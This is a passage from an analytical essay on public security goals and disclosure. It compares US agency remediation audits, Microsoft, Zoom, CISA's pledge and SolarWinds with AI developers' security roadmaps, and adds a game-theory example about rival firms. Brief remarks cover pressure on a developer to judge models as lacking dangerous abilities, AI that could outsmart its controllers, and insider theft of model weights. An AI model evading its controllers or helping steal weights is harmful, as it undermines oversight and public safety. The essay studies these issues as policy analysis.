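| Milestones with interim dates | Log all access to weights by 31 March; start reviewing the logs by 30 April; test the programme by 15 June |
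| Changes to milestones | Log review moved to 20 May because hiring took longer than expected |
| How the weakness was identified | Outside security review in January |
| Status | Ongoing |

Because changes go in a separate column, readers can see both the old date and the new one. USDA's procedures also separate finishing a repair from proving that it worked. According to USDA OIG's *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026), staff must provide the evidence, and monthly reviews are supposed to reopen entries that have too little of it.

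A completed list would be very useful to an attacker, so agencies normally keep theirs from the public. Even the blank USDA form is labeled "Controlled Unclassified Information", a government term for material that isn't secret but still needs protection. The main outside readers are the budget office and the agency's inspector general, an independent watchdog with access to its records.

### What the auditors found

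The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, created 12,089 of these plans between January 2005 and August 2022. It had dealt with 9,534 of them and still had 2,555 open, according to *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2023), a report by its watchdog, TIGTA. More than 500 of the open plans, about one in five, were late. Of the late plans, 23 concerned critical or high risks, and four of those covered weaknesses that the IRS had first identified in 2017.

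The team overseeing the plans had shrunk from 16 people in 2016 to eight, so each person had about 225 active plans to manage. In one research unit, 140 of 160 active plans were late. After the auditors first interviewed that unit, it sent in evidence to close 25 of them. The audit may have prompted some repairs, or staff may have already made them without filing the paperwork.

TIGTA also examined a sample of 401 plans and found that 74% lacked a required status update, a required comment on the due date or a good enough reason for changing it. The sample wasn't random, so the figure may not hold for the whole agency. But it suggests that a rule requiring explanations for missed dates has little effect unless someone enforces it.

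The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has reported better results. Congress required an independent assessment of VA's security, in which MITRE, a nonprofit that runs government research centres, found 442 weaknesses in five important systems. VA reported that it had fixed 215 by October 2024 and 379 (86%) by July 2025, according to *Cybersecurity* (2025) by GAO, Congress's auditor.

The remaining 14% included two high-risk weaknesses that had been open for 17 to 21 months, although VA's policy allows 60 days to fix such problems. The planned repair date for one high-risk weakness had passed 15 months earlier, and VA had not set a new one. VA had also planned to finish three of the five systems by the end of March 2025, but by July it had finished only one. The 86% figure is accurate, but it doesn't show how serious or overdue the remaining work was. Anthropic's goal of completing "a strong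 majority" of its security improvements could produce a similar figure.

A list can also look good because it is incomplete. At the government's personnel office, OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) found more than 740 security controls that 35 systems met only partly or not at all, but only 208 open plans. One plan can cover several controls, but the auditors still treated the difference as a failure to track risks. In VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an outside accounting firm found that some known deficiencies at VA were never added to the plans. VA rejected the recommendations, saying that many of the actions were already under way or complete.

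An organisation can also shorten its list without fixing anything. NRC OIG recorded that the US nuclear regulator cut its open plans by more than half, to 2,505, after its security chief approved closing entries for findings that were no longer relevant. Those closures may have been sensible, but readers can't tell them from repairs by the count alone.

Marking an entry complete doesn't prove that the work was done properly, either. TIGTA's *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses* (2024), a follow-up audit at the tax agency, found repairs that the agency had not adequately documented or effectively carried out.

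*The POA&M Problem* (Shnider, 2025), written by an executive at a company that assesses cloud suppliers, argues that the POA&M, which grew out of budget planning, is poorly designed for security and may itself have become a major risk. The audits support a narrower criticism. They mostly describe missing staff, missing entries and deadlines nobody enforced, which could also ruin a better-designed list.

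Secrecy limits what the public learns even from the audits. USDA's watchdog blacked out its figures on late repairs but disclosed that agencies were failing to record completion dates and milestones. SSA OIG's *Plans of Action and Milestones* (2025) reported problems with how the Social Security Administration created, updated and closed its plans, but withheld the details. A 2026 audit found that the Federal Aviation Administration was not sharing enough about its weaknesses even with its parent department, according to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*.

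Still, the tax agency's audit shows how much an auditor can publish without revealing weaknesses that attackers could exploit. It gave the number of open and late plans, their severity and the age of the worst ones, but did not describe the weaknesses themselves.

### Microsoft's progress reports

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about two dozen organisations, including US government departments. A government review board later called the breach preventable and urged Microsoft to publish a plan for security reforms with specific timelines. Microsoft had already launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and has since published progress reports on it.

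In its second report, *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft said it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. The programme had 28 objectives, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft said in April 2025 that five were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress, which left 12 in a vaguer category of continuing work.

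Those are Microsoft's own grades, and "significant progress" is hard to prove wrong. The figure for engineers measures effort, as does OpenAI's 20% of extra computing power for monitoring, and neither shows how much harder a break-in has become. In November 2025, Microsoft summed up its results as "steady progress in every area" in another *Securing our future* post (2025). Its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) added something more useful by matching the work to a widely used US government security framework. Customers could then compare Microsoft's categories with their own, though they still had to trust its account of what it had done.

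Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a sceptical article about an earlier report, disputed the claim that the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. It pointed out that Microsoft had stopped developing its core software for a security campaign 22 years before, but had not done so for SFI. The article still described the company as seemingly sincere. A company that halts other work gives up product development, so a halt is better evidence of its priorities than a headcount, but it isn't evidence that the security work succeeded.

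Completing the original objectives might not be enough. Microsoft observed in its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) that attackers look for another path when it closes one, and that AI now helps them find new paths faster. A fixed list of 28 objectives can therefore be nearly complete while the security it was meant to provide is still some way off.

### The Secure by Design pledge

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a voluntary pledge for software companies in May 2024. Nearly 70 companies signed at the start, and *CISA's Secure By Design* (Cobb, 2024) reports 199 signers by September.

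Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise a good-faith effort over one year toward seven goals, including wider use of multifactor login, fewer default passwords and a public policy for receiving reports of software flaws. A company that makes measurable progress on a goal should publish how it did so, but one that doesn't is only encouraged to tell CISA what it tried and what got in the way.

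This design tends to leave failures out of the public record. Suppose Larkfield signs, makes progress on four goals and gets nowhere on the other three. It can publish four posts about its progress and discuss the other goals privately or not at all. Someone who reads only the posts will think too highly of Larkfield, even if the posts are accurate.

The goals also set a fairly low bar. To meet the multifactor login goal, a company has to show that it took actions to measurably increase use, so a small increase from a very low starting point could be enough. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* pointed out that companies might pick the goals they liked and that CISA would have little recourse if they did.

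Halfway through the first year of CISA's secure-by-design pledge, Jack Cable, who helped lead it, said it had "exceeded expectations" (The Record, *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). Cable was well placed to know, but he was judging his own programme. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects posts that the companies wrote themselves, such as Cloudflare's on reducing whole classes of software flaws. The posts give useful examples but don't show what share of the nearly 200 signatories met their commitments.

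### Zoom's 90 days

Zoom's plan was much shorter and easier to grade. Millions of people began using its video calls in early 2020, and strangers started breaking into meetings. On 1 April, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, promised a 90-day programme of security and privacy improvements, according to Computer Weekly.

Zoom made seven commitments: to stop work on features unrelated to security, review its security with outside experts, prepare a transparency report on requests for user data, improve its bug bounty, form a council of security chiefs from other companies, commission penetration tests, and hold a weekly public webinar. It announced the council and the first webinar within eight days, and hired Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, as an outside adviser (Zoom, 2020).

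At the end, Zoom reported on each commitment. It had kept the freeze and released more than 100 features related to security, privacy or safety, according to CRN India's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan reinforced its commitment to privacy and security standards*. These included stronger encryption and safer default settings for meetings. But it had no transparency report. UC Today quoted Zoom as saying it had made "significant progress in defining the framework and approach" for one. TechRadar's headline was *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone*.

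By its own account, Zoom met six of seven commitments. Most of the six were actions, such as holding webinars, that a company can complete without becoming safer. The missed one required a finished document by a known date, so reporters could spot the miss despite Zoom's soft wording. Anthropic used similar wording when it said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", but this attracted less attention, perhaps because far fewer people were waiting for a mock research environment.

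In November 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement over allegations that Zoom had misled users for years about its encryption. The settlement required Zoom to run a full security programme and undergo an independent assessment every other year. The 90-day plan had required no such assessment after it ended.

### Investors and the SolarWinds case

Companies with publicly traded shares in the US also have to tell investors about security. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules in 2023 that required these companies to report a security incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They also had to describe each year how they managed cyber risks and who oversaw that work.

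Neither duty required companies to list known weaknesses or say when they would fix them, so a company could comply with an annual description general enough to fit most of its competitors. Companies could also leave technical details out of an incident report if publishing them would hamper the response. The four days for reporting an incident began when the company decided it was material, so a company that was slow to understand what had happened got more time. Under a rule like this, OpenAI's delay in responding to the early signs of the Hugging Face breach would not have counted toward the four days.

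The SEC's case against SolarWinds tested what happens when a company's public security claims differ from its private assessments. SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, discovered in 2020 that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its main product, Orion. A "Security Statement" on the company's website described good access controls and password practices. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that staff had known of serious weaknesses in both areas. An engineer had warned in 2018 that the company's remote access was "not very secure".

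The SolarWinds case was the first in which the SEC named a cybersecurity professional as an individual defendant, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). In July 2024, the court dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the company's Security Statement continue. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that the court found the SEC had plausibly alleged the statement was false about access controls and passwords. The court dismissed claims over the company's other public statements before the attack as puffery, too vague for an investor to rely on. It also found that SolarWinds' first filings about the attack were not misleading.

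The SEC permanently dropped the case on 20 November 2025, before any trial, "in the exercise of its discretion" (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). The Record's *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit* quotes the company calling the dismissal a vindication. McGuireWoods suggests that the SEC may have doubted it could prove its claims, but nobody outside the SEC knows the reason. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false.

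After the July 2024 ruling, a cautious lawyer could easily conclude that a company should say as little as possible about its security, because SolarWinds got into trouble for its specific claims about passwords and access but not for its vague ones. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would discourage security staff from writing weaknesses down, because their honest internal risk assessments could be used against them. The dismissal probably eased that fear, but it didn't establish a rule that would prevent a similar case.

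However, the problem for SolarWinds was the alleged difference between what it told the public and what its staff told each other. A company that openly says it can't stop sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic does, has less to fear from employees writing the same in an internal memo.

### What AI developers can borrow

The government's lists offer AI developers the most to copy, despite their poor results. A developer could keep the details of its weaknesses private and still publish how many were open, how many were overdue, how serious those were and how old the oldest was. It would need to report the weaknesses it had fixed separately from those it had decided no longer mattered. This would suit Anthropic's hardening programme well, since it has a list of improvements and a due date but no published running count.

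Such numbers are much more useful if someone outside the team checks the list they are based on. Inspectors general can read an agency's plans, look for weaknesses the plans omit, and publish findings the agency dislikes. Anthropic shows its full roadmap to its staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but none of them is responsible for auditing it and publishing the results.

Developers could follow the example of Zoom, which reported on all its commitments in one place on one day, including the one it missed. OpenAI's August 2026 promises were spread across different posts and came due at different times, so readers had to keep track of them themselves. The Secure by Design pledge is a warning against publishing successes on a website while discussing failures only in private.

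Other features depend on conditions that AI developers don't share. Zoom's users could see whether meetings had passwords by default, and independent researchers can test a software company's products. But outsiders can't legally try to steal an AI developer's model weights to test how well it protects them.

Federal agencies also measure themselves against a detailed government catalogue of security controls, and many of their weaknesses have known fixes, such as installing a patch, so deadlines of 30 or 60 days make sense. But RAND's experts couldn't agree on what SL4 and SL5 require, and some of the work involves new chips and buildings. A developer that adopted the government's deadlines for everything would either miss the deadlines for nearly all the hard tasks or leave those tasks off its list.

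Investor disclosure fits worst, because the test for reporting an incident is whether it matters to shareholders. Suppose a thief copies an old model that earns its developer almost nothing but can still help a beginner make a biological weapon. Shareholders might lose very little, so the company could reasonably decide it had nothing material to report.

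## Whether public goals lead to more security work

Zoom, Microsoft and the US tax agency all did security work under recorded plans, but nobody can say how much they would have done without those plans. The same problem applies to Anthropic's roadmap, which depends on the idea that announcing a goal makes a company do work it would otherwise put off.

The argument for publishing goals has four premises:

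1. Once a company announces a goal, the goal becomes a priority inside the company.
2. Missing the goal costs the company enough to matter.
3. The company chooses the right goals.
4. Other developers publish similar goals, or come under pressure to.

A company might do much more security work because of its public goals and still be no safer, if it picked the wrong goals. And if only one developer improves its security, a thief can steal a similar model from a rival.

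### How a goal becomes a priority

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on the idea behind policies like Anthropic's, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and then led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. His clearest example of a policy forcing a company to act is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on a few dangerous topics better than they would have without something very like its policy. Researchers prioritized the filters that screen for dangerous requests largely because the policy created pressure to have them.

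Building the filters was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into live systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who got an exemption, and work with the partners that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms. These people had different managers, and many were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. Because the company had stated the goal publicly, they all knew its leaders wanted to meet it.

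Public reporting also made the protections harder to weaken. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on how it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later considered changing a filter or granting an exemption, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

This is decent evidence that a public goal can organise a company. But Karnofsky was judging a kind of policy he had helped to invent, and we can't observe what Anthropic would have done without it. The goal also didn't prevent the fault that left contractors' exchanges without the biological weapons filters for nearly a year.

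The example also dates from a time when Anthropic's policy required these protections before release, so it supports binding commitments at least as well as it supports the graded goals that replaced them. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. If so, graded goals should create much of the same pressure, but he calls this an open question.

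Anthropic doesn't always think a public deadline helps. In *Previous goals*, it explains that it set no follow-up goal on data retention because "other internal processes" would push the work along. Some of the goals it did publish may also have been met without a public deadline. Anthropic finished its red-teaming goal almost three months early, perhaps because the deadline motivated people or because the goal was easier than it looked.

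According to Karnofsky, when Anthropic chose its goals, it asked who would need to be involved in each one and whether those people thought it was doable. This is a sensible way to plan, but it makes a high completion rate weak evidence that publishing the goals made people work harder.

Leaders can also tell staff what they want through an internal memo. Publishing the goal does more than a memo mainly if the company minds being seen to miss it.

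### What it costs to miss a goal

Karnofsky thinks that if a company misses a public goal, it will be embarrassed, its leaders will be annoyed, and performance reviews will reflect the failure. He accepts that these consequences are weaker than having to stop training new models, but prefers them because of what he saw when Anthropic tried to prepare for ASL-4.

Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3, but they found the goal of keeping out state-backed attackers abstract and daunting. They could either gamble on projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he would get a faster time by trying to beat his personal record rather than the world record.

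The severe penalty also affected how Anthropic assessed its models. If it declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, its own policy could require it to stop or slow down. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track, though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, also describes this incentive and warns that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

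Karnofsky also worries that a company can commit itself to the wrong requirements. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose, and meeting it can take time away from more useful work. He therefore wants goals that are ambitious but achievable, and that the company can change as it learns more.

Mowshowitz thinks this gives up the main benefit the old safety levels had for outsiders, which was that Anthropic had to do what it had promised even if that became expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and doubts that anything in it will bind Anthropic in an important way. If a company only has to convince itself that its models are safe enough, it can always do so when the decision matters enough to the business.

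Williams and Freund were also worried when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but less so than many other critics. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and its old policy had an exception for cases involving less careful competitors. If nobody believed the promise, dropping it should make little difference to how much security work Anthropic does.

Karnofsky's own account suggests that people inside Anthropic at least partly believed the company would pause. The prospect of a pause would hardly have put enormous pressure on the company's risk assessments if nobody had expected one. A prospect real enough to distort those assessments probably also motivated some security work.

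Whether a goal leads to more security work probably depends on whether the company can meet it. Suppose Larkfield, the invented firm, can't release its next model until it has a copy-resistant interface to the weights, and its engineers can build one in three months. The rule gives everyone a strong reason to build it. If the rule instead requires protection from the most capable states within three months, no amount of effort will be enough, and the firm's easiest response is to change the rule or argue that it doesn't apply. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore strongest for well-understood protections that a company could finish soon, while Karnofsky's defence is strongest for SL4 and SL5.

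A developer can also meet or postpone graded goals without doing more security work. If Larkfield expected to finish by April, it could announce a target of 30 June and then report that it was two months early. If it fell behind, it could move the date and say that other work mattered more. Mowshowitz complains that even the goals Anthropic calls ambitious don't look ambitious to him.

Karnofsky objects to the idea that Anthropic can revise its promises whenever it likes. He began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year. But that was a rewrite of the whole policy, and the board has to approve such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.4 of the policy sets no such procedure for changing the roadmap. Mowshowitz says he would take the word "commitment" more seriously if changing one required a slower and clearer process. Anthropic could apply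 that idea to the roadmap fairly easily, for example by requiring the trust's approval to postpone a deadline.

As another compromise, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. A company can keep such a promise even if the research fails, so it has less reason to set easy targets. But the promise would still be about effort, and readers can learn little about results from figures like Microsoft's 34,000 engineers.

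The Hugging Face breach shows that other pressures can be much stronger than public goals. OpenAI said in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though no dated public goal required that work. A serious breach can apparently lead a developer to commit more resources to security in a few weeks than the prospect of an embarrassing grade would, but only after the damage is done. Public goals are useful if they get some of that work done before a breach.

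### Whether companies choose the right goals

Karnofsky has a mixed view of ASL-3 security. He thinks it was good that the policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster. But the policy also led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, and especially on limiting how much data could leave its systems.

Those bandwidth limits slow a thief down. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need more than two days at ten megabytes per second. The limits don't stop an intruder from altering training data, and they offer little protection for a valuable research method that fits in a short document.

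Karnofsky still considers the limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic may have neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small repairs that help against all sorts of attackers. He takes some of the blame because he had himself emphasised protecting model weights.

Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 had to stop a sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky thinks that stopping such an employee was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the easier standard even without the limits on outbound data. If he is right, those limits, one of the policy's most visible security projects, weren't needed to meet the standard Anthropic eventually adopted. They may still have made theft harder, but the public goal was a poor guide to how much effort they deserved.

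A public goal can easily favour work like a data limit, which is a single project that a company can name, schedule and report as finished. Ordinary hardening might involve 200 minor fixes, most of which sound dull and some of which would be unwise to describe publicly. A security chief who must show progress by a deadline has a reason to choose the data limit, even if the 200 fixes would improve security more.

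Anthropic's roadmap partly corrects this by including "Leveling up across the board", which is about ordinary hardening. In May the company postponed its mock research environment to put more resources into that hardening. A binding deadline might have kept people working on the mock environment, even if it was less useful. This is the best case so far for letting a company change its goals, although it depends on Anthropic's own judgement that the hardening was worth more.

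Unless Anthropic publishes a running count, outsiders will find it much harder to check progress on a private list of repairs than to check whether a prototype due on 30 September is ready on time.

Mowshowitz disagrees more fundamentally with the choice of goals. He thinks Anthropic's planned measures for AI that automates research mostly deal with misuse, theft and bad behaviour already present in a model. In his view, they don't address the central danger that such AI could improve very quickly and outsmart the people trying to control it. Better security would help keep a model out of a rival's hands, but a company could meet all its security goals without solving the problem of controlling such AI.

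### Whether other developers follow

Anthropic has some reason to expect other developers to adopt roadmaps and Risk Reports like its own. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. They hope developers will follow Anthropic again, but worry that some will copy only the weaker commitments.

Karnofsky accepts that a flexible policy also lets a company do nothing. He no longer expects companies to compete mainly over the wording of their policies. He hopes that a few will publish good roadmaps and reports because they have staff who care, and that outsiders will then ask the rest why theirs are worse. How much pressure that creates depends on how worried people are about AI.

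There is little sign so far that other developers have followed Anthropic's example. Nine months after Anthropic's roadmap appeared, OpenAI had apparently published no equivalent. OpenAI's plan for security testing with Cathedral, announced on 2 November, doesn't appear to include dated goals that readers could grade. It is less clear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has published such a roadmap.

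Nine months is also a short time for a new practice to spread, and companies may copy some kinds of disclosure faster than others. Three of OpenAI's rivals acknowledged similar incidents within weeks of its admission about Hugging Face. Roadmaps may spread more slowly, because a company that publishes one creates new deadlines that it could miss.

Anthropic's roadmap could also affect other developers through legislation. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a lot about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry down, so they can more easily require something that companies already do. If Anthropic can publish graded goals and stay competitive, its rivals will find it harder to argue that nobody could comply with a law requiring the same.

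### Stein-Perlman's proposal

Some security measures are too costly for a company to adopt alone, even if its roadmap is embarrassing. Stein-Perlman thinks SL5 is one of them. So in 2025 he wanted each developer to say what security would be appropriate if it had no competitors, admit whenever it fell short of it, and call loudly for all frontier developers to improve together.

Larkfield could follow this advice without building any new protections. It might say that it is at SL2, that its next model should have SL4, and that it won't move to SL4 while its rivals stay where they are. That statement wouldn't immediately make customers safer, but if four rivals said the same, lawmakers would know that a common SL4 rule would require only what all five companies already considered appropriate.

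Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations and Risk Reports together come close to what Stein-Perlman asked for. Anthropic also says it will promote the recommendations through policy work. Williams and Freund think it should do more of this, because Anthropic justifies dropping the old commitments by arguing that one company can't solve the problem alone.

Anthropic's recommended level is lower than Stein-Perlman expected. He thought companies would probably name SL5 for AI that made their staff ten times faster, which he estimated would roughly triple the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 once the pace has doubled. The AI in these two cases differs somewhat in ability, but probably not enough to explain a gap of a whole security level.

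Recommending a measure also doesn't commit a company to adopting it if others do. Karnofsky acknowledges that regulators could dismiss the recommendations as empty talk, since companies describe what would make AI safe without planning to do it themselves. But regulators could also conclude that they can't leave making AI safe to companies. He thinks both reactions would be largely correct.

OpenAI has moved partly in the same direction. In September 2026, it called on governments to establish "shared safety bars" for when AI development should slow or stop, and said meeting those bars should come before faster progress. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger security standards across the industry. But OpenAI still hasn't said which attackers its most dangerous models should withstand.

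### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic makes some conditional promises in an appendix to its policy. It calls a model "highly capable" if the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it promises to delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
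| All competitors at that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor has weak protections | Nothing specific | No, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

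Anthropic added the statement about considering a pause in April; it was not in version 3.0. Mowshowitz had pointed out that the February text didn't cover the case where a close competitor has worse protections, which he considered the most likely one. He presumed that Anthropic would then carry on if it thought its own protections were sufficiently better.

The promises to delay also apply only to models that can automate AI research, which is one of the two cases in which Anthropic recommends SL4. The other is a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. If Anthropic had a model like that which couldn't automate AI research, and every rival had SL4 for theirs, Anthropic would promise only to make a significant effort to catch up.

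That promise to make an effort is still the most useful of the three in ordinary circumstances, because it doesn't depend on anyone having built extremely advanced AI. Williams and Freund welcome it as support for a "race to the top" and encourage other companies to copy it. They add that Anthropic used to start from strong future protections and lower them if competitors did less, but now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

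The cost condition could exempt Anthropic from its promise in many cases. For example, a rival that designs its own chips might add a feature that keeps weights encrypted while in use. A company that buys its chips might have to pay far more for the same protection, or wait years for it, and then the promise wouldn't apply. The promise also applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that the rival's protection exists.

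Karnofsky says these promises mainly signal Anthropic's intentions and that their benefits and drawbacks are both probably small. He wouldn't want Anthropic to promise to pause whenever it lacked proof of a rival's security, because such proof is hard to get and the company could be bound to a costly decision that nobody thought was right. But he thinks the effect could be significant if all the leading companies made and kept similar promises.

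### An example with two developers

Suppose Larkfield has one rival, Castlemere, also fictional. Each has to choose between strong security, which slows it down, and ordinary security. The table gives Larkfield's payoff first and Castlemere's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Castlemere: strong | Castlemere: ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield: strong** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Larkfield: ordinary** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

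If Larkfield and Castlemere both choose strong security, neither falls behind and both models are hard to steal. If only Larkfield does, it loses customers to Castlemere, and thieves can still steal Castlemere's similar model. If neither does, they compete on equal terms, but both models are easier to steal.

Each firm prefers to match the other's level of security. If the other has strong security, matching it gives a firm 4 rather than 3, and if the other has ordinary security, matching it gives 2 rather than 0. Both could therefore remain at ordinary security even though they would be better off if both had strong security.

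Larkfield's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to Castlemere having strong security. Strong security is worth 4*p* to Larkfield on average, and ordinary security is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Strong security is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If *p* is one-half, strong security is worth 2 and ordinary security is worth 2.5, so Larkfield chooses ordinary security.

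Now Castlemere announces that its security is strong. Suppose every firm with strong security would say so, but so would 80% of firms with ordinary security. Starting from even odds, Larkfield should now think there is a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) chance that the claim is true, or about 56%, which is still too low to change its choice.

If outside checks let only 20% of firms with ordinary security falsely claim strong security, the chance that a firm making the claim has strong security would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Strong security would then be worth about 3.3 to Larkfield and ordinary security about 2.8, so it would choose strong security. Disclosure works here because a firm with poor security would struggle to make the same claim. Stein-Perlman doubted in 2025 that companies could provide such proof, arguing that even a company that wants to demonstrate its security level can't simply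 choose to do so.

A promise to match can also help, because it makes going first less risky. Suppose Larkfield will keep ordinary security unless Castlemere adopts strong security first. Castlemere gets 2 if it keeps ordinary security too. If it adopts strong security, it gets 4 when Larkfield follows and 0 when Larkfield doesn't. Castlemere should therefore go first if it thinks Larkfield is more than 50% likely to follow. A firm promise might persuade it of that, but a promise to make "a significant effort" might not.

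More rivals make the problem harder. Suppose Larkfield has four rivals and gets the payoff of 0 if any one of them has weak security. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of having strong security, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just below the two-thirds that Larkfield needs.

The example also assumes that neither firm wants to take advantage of the other. If the payoff for having ordinary security while the other firm has strong security were 5 instead of 3, each firm would choose ordinary security whatever the other did. Better disclosure wouldn't help, because Castlemere would still prefer to race ahead even if it were certain that Larkfield was secure. Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause or slowdown as an opportunity, and they might react the same way to a rival that slowed down for security.

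A fine could change that choice. With the payoff at 5, a fine worth more than 2 to each firm would make strong security the better option in every case. Someone would need the power to impose it. OpenAI argued in September that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

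## Whether publishing gaps helps attackers

Attackers can read a developer's published security plans, just as rivals and lawmakers can. Suppose Larkfield announces on 1 April that it still has no insider-threat programme and expects to have one by 30 June. A foreign intelligence service that was going to spend months looking for a way in can now skip much of that work, because it knows that it should recruit an employee and that it has three months to do so. If Larkfield falls behind and honestly moves the date to September, the service learns that it has more time.

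The objection that publishing gaps helps attackers is stronger for AI developers than for ordinary software companies. When a software company announces a flaw, its customers can install a fix or switch off the affected feature. Nobody outside Larkfield can do much to protect its model weights, so most readers can't act on a warning. Nobody can take back a stolen copy either, so a repair only helps if it is finished before the theft.

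People who favour publishing usually answer that secrecy protects less than it seems to, and that developers close gaps sooner under public pressure. How true each claim is depends on the gap and the attacker.

### When secrecy works

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of principles for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, points out that the designer only has to assume the enemy knows the method and doesn't have to publish it.

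By that standard, Larkfield could safely describe a rule that two employees must approve any access to its weights, because a thief who read about the rule would still need the second employee. But Kerckhoffs was describing a sound system, and a security gap is a flaw in the system. His principle is a reason to close the gap, and people who cite it as a reason to announce the gap are applying it too broadly.

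Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy adviser, used the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain when secrecy helps defenders in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). The pit works well against the first trespasser, but once someone has fallen in, others walk around it. A hidden camera stays useful for much longer, because an intruder can pass it many times without learning that it exists. Secrecy therefore helps most with surveillance and with defences that an attacker meets only once, and least with defences that attackers can test easily and repeatedly.

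Attackers can repeatedly probe an AI developer's login pages and public interfaces, so secrecy about those defenses soon stops helping. Secrecy about how the developer monitors staff probably stays useful for longer. An attempt to steal model weights through a recruited employee is close to a first-time attack, since a spy who succeeds doesn't need to come back.

Swire later turned this into a model with two questions: how much does disclosure help attackers, and how much does it help defenders? Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the 2004 article, which gives each combination a name:

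| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

According to Swire, disclosure helps most in the open source case, where many outsiders need the information and nobody can share it with defenders without also reaching attackers. It does the most harm in the military case, where defenders can reliably recognise one another and a chain of command can order repairs.

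Most of a developer's own weaknesses look like the military case on this test. Larkfield knows who its security engineers are and can tell them about a gap privately. However, its managers may know about the gap and still not want to pay for the repair. The main benefit of publishing here is accountability, which Swire also discusses, because publishing puts pressure on the people who control the budget. Weaknesses that every developer shares, such as AI chips that can't resist physical attack, fit the information-sharing case better, because rivals and chipmakers can use what they read.

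Swire's conclusion that computer security and physical security don't necessarily differ annoyed some specialists. Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, replied that a person notices a stolen chair but may not notice a hacked computer. That difference weakens the case for secrecy, because a company that hides a gap can't be sure nobody has already found and used it.

### What different attackers already know

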